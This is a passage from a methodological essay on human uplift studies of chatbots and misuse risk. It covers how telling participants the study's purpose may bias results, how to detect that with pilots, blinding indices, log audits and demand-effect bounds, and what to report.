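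An ordinary trial of 157 people, split four ways, would detect the 12-point interaction only about one time in seven. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* cautions that testing for an interaction in a trial too small to detect it reliably can give a false sense of consistency. To show that framing doesn't matter, a team would need an equivalence test, in which it sets a margin beforehand and shows that the interaction lies within it. With a margin of five points and no true interaction, this would take roughly 11,000 people.

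The result can also depend on how the team measures uplift. If success rates fall by the same proportion in both arms, the difference between them changes but the ratio does not. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* therefore advises researchers to choose the measure before they analyse the data, and to prefer the one they expect to vary least between groups. That may be the ratio, but ratios are unstable when few people succeed, and detecting a fall in the uplift ratio from 2 to 1.5 would take about 5,300 people.

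### Testing the wording by itself

A team can learn something from a much smaller experiment that randomises only the framing. Kypri, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of study design and allocation on self-reported alcohol consumption*, did this with 6,788 New Zealand students who drank moderately or heavily. They told one group that its drinking would simply be recorded twice, a second that it was the control group in an intervention trial, and a third that it would receive the intervention. All three groups got a link to the same page of alcohol education.

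A month later, the groups reported similar drinking, but they had treated the page differently. In the supposed intervention group, 78% opened it, compared with 59% and 57% in the others, and the median reading time was 35 seconds instead of seven or eight. An uplift pilot should therefore record what participants do during the task as well as whether they succeed, because framing may change their behavior without changing their success.

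The pilot should also vary one thing at a time. The protocol for the alcohol trial, *Effects of Study Design and Allocation on participant behaviour*, describes an earlier dental experiment that compared people who believed they were testing a new toothpaste with people who didn't know they were in a study. The difference was very large, about 1.5 standard deviations, but it could have come from the toothpaste story, the consent procedure or knowing they were in a study. In an uplift pilot, both forms should have the same length, the same notice about logging and the same paragraph on the right to leave.

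The invented laboratory could run a pilot in which everyone gets a chatbot and an hour of harmless written work, and half are told the study's full purpose. If disclosure lowered success from 40% to 24%, the pilot would need about 260 people to detect it. That result would show that the wording changes how people work with a chatbot. To find out whether it biases uplift, the laboratory would also need to know how disclosure affects people without a chatbot, and an internet-only pilot would need about 2,900 people to detect a fall from 20% to 16%. An hour of writing also can't show whether disclosure affects persistence in longer laboratory work, such as whether someone would start a third cell culture in week six.

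### Asking participants what they thought

Any team can ask participants about the purpose at the end of a study. The order of the questions matters because each one reveals more than the last:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. Did you ever think it had a purpose that we hadn't mentioned? If so, what was it, when did you first think so, and why?
3. Did that idea change what you searched for, asked the chatbot or wrote down?
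4. Which of these purposes comes closest to the real one?

Participants should answer each question before they see the next, and finish them all before the debriefing. A team that skips the open questions may misread the answers to the closed one. Kypri and colleagues asked students how the alcohol study was designed, and 78% or 79% in every group chose "following up a group of student drinkers over time". The only other choices were "two separate surveys" and "other", so students who believed they were in an intervention trial had no option that described it. The similar percentages therefore don't necessarily mean that the framing barely registered.

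A closed list also lets some participants guess correctly, but a team can correct for this. In Mummolo and Peterson's survey, 33% chose correctly, and about 15% would have by chance. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed at random, the share who knew it was (33 − 15) / (100 − 15), or about 21%.

Asking participants whether they suspect a hidden purpose can make them suspicious. A novice who is asked this in week two, with six weeks of work left, may start to wonder why she is growing cells when she hadn't before. Waiting until the end avoids this, but by then she may not remember when she became suspicious, or may claim to have known all along. A team that needs earlier answers could ask a random half of the participants and check whether they behave differently from the rest afterwards.

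Participants may also hide what they guessed if they think admitting it could cost them their pay. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested an amnesty after the study, in which members of the comparison group can admit to using AI without penalty. The amnesty could also cover participants who guessed the study's purpose or held back because of it.

The team should not remove people who guessed the purpose from the main analysis. Suppose each arm of the invented study has 100 people, and guessing changes nobody's performance. In the AI arm, 30 people guess because their ambitious questions drew refusals, and 18 of them succeed. In the internet-only arm, ten people guess and three of them succeed. Without the guessers, the success rates are 22 out of 70 and 17 out of 90, or about 31% and 19%. The uplift falls from 20 points to about 13 only because the team removed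 more of the able people from the AI arm than from the other. Random assignment made the arms comparable at the start, and excluding people based on something that happened later undoes that. A second analysis without the guessers is acceptable if the team planned it in advance and labels it clearly.

### Borrowing an index from drug trials

Drug researchers sometimes ask patients which treatment they think they received and calculate a blinding index from the answers. An uplift team can do the same with participants' guesses about the study's purpose. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) describe the simplest version in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. They subtract the share of one arm that makes a given guess from the share of the other arm that makes it.

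If 45 of 100 people in the AI arm and 25 of 100 in the internet-only arm think the study measures misuse risk, the index is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.32. Something in the AI arm, perhaps the chatbot's refusals, probably revealed the purpose.

Petroff and colleagues consider blinding successful whenever both arms hold the same beliefs, even if 90% of patients make the same guess. This standard is too lenient for an uplift study. If everyone guessed the purpose, the index would be zero, but the study would have measured uplift among people who knew about the danger, and that knowledge might still hold back the AI arm more than the control arm. The team should therefore report the share of each arm that guessed the purpose, as well as the difference between the two.

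Two older indices are less suited to guesses about a study's purpose. The Bang index subtracts wrong guesses from right ones within each arm and treats zero as ideal, which assumes that uninformed people are right half the time. The James index gives most weight to people who answer "I don't know". *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) shows how much the indices can differ. In one invented trial, 15 of 100 patients in each arm name their treatment correctly and the rest say they don't know. The James index is 0.85, where 1 is perfect blinding. The simple index is 1, its worst value, if the "don't know" answers are dropped, but 0.15 if they are divided equally between the two guesses, as Petroff and colleagues do.

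How many people say "I don't know" depends partly on who asks. In a heart trial run by Petroff and colleagues, 29% of patients gave this answer at one site and 72% at another. Petroff and colleagues would make everyone guess, but Muñoz Laguna and colleagues point out that forced guessing hides real uncertainty and leads some people to leave the question blank. An uplift team wants to know how many participants had no idea about the purpose, so it would do better to keep the "I don't know" option and report those answers separately. No index calculated from the answers measures how much a belief changed the result.

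### Reading the logs

Participants can misremember what they avoided, but search and chat records can show which topics they left out. Practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' paper noted that uplift studies produce unusually detailed logs, which researchers can audit afterwards. Before the study, the invented laboratory could list the questions a novice needs to answer and have outsiders rate how suspicious each would look in a study of weapons. If participants who know the purpose ask fewer of the suspicious-looking questions than participants who don't know it, but just as many of the innocent ones, they are probably censoring themselves. If they ask fewer questions of every kind, they are more likely to be making less effort. Penney used the same reasoning to compare sensitive and less sensitive Wikipedia articles.

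Comparing question counts between framings also takes fewer participants than comparing pass rates. About 126 participants, half with each framing, would be enough to detect a drop of half a standard deviation. But a study that uses only one framing has no logs from a second framing to compare. Comparing its chatbot and search-engine arms helps little, because people ask a chatbot different things than they type into a search engine. Logs also leave out what participants looked up on their own phones, and if the logging itself frightens people, it will affect participants under both framings.

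### Pushing on purpose

A team can also create demand deliberately to see how much participants respond, as de Quidt and colleagues did. In a short pilot, the laboratory would tell some people in each arm that it expects them to do better than usual, and others that it expects them to do worse. Suppose that scores out of 100 come out like this:

| | Told to expect better | Told to expect worse |
|---|---|---|
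| AI arm | 60 | 52 |
| Internet-only arm | 45 | 41 |

The uplift without demand effects should then lie between 7 points (52 − 45) and 19 points (60 − 41). This holds only if the deliberate signals are stronger than any hint in the ordinary instructions, and if participants change their behavior in the direction signaled. The bounds account only for the wish to please researchers, not for fear of being logged or moral objections to the study.

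### What a report should state

Most teams will not run any of these experiments, but every team can publish what it told participants. Reporting four items would let readers judge the framing themselves.

| What to report | How the invented laboratory might report it |
|---|---|
| The exact recruitment, consent and task text | The full wording in an appendix, with the date of any change |
| What the team withheld, and from whom | "Neither the participants nor the staff who supervised them knew that the study assessed misuse risk." |
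| The share who guessed | "Before the debriefing, 45 of 100 people in the AI arm and 25 of 100 in the internet-only arm named misuse in answer to an open question." |
| The debriefing | "Staff explained the purpose in person to 180 of 200 participants and wrote to the rest. Six people withdrew their data." |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks teams to share their instructions and to report whether participants, staff, assessors and analysts each knew which arm participants were in. Teams could report who knew the study's purpose in the same way. They sometimes can't publish hazardous task sheets for security reasons, so one of Paskov and colleagues' practitioners proposed tiered access, in which approved readers see more than the public does. The sentence telling participants the study's purpose is rarely hazardous, so teams can usually publish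 it.

The debriefing entry should include how many people the debriefing reached. McCambridge, Kypri and Wilson (2012), in *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?*, randomly assigned 11,943 participants in the alcohol project to receive an email containing either the explanation or only a link to it. Just 24% of the people who got the link opened the page, so the rest of that group never learned that the researchers had deceived them. Explaining in person on the last day of a laboratory trial would reach nearly everyone still there, but would miss those who had already left, some of them perhaps because they had guessed the purpose.
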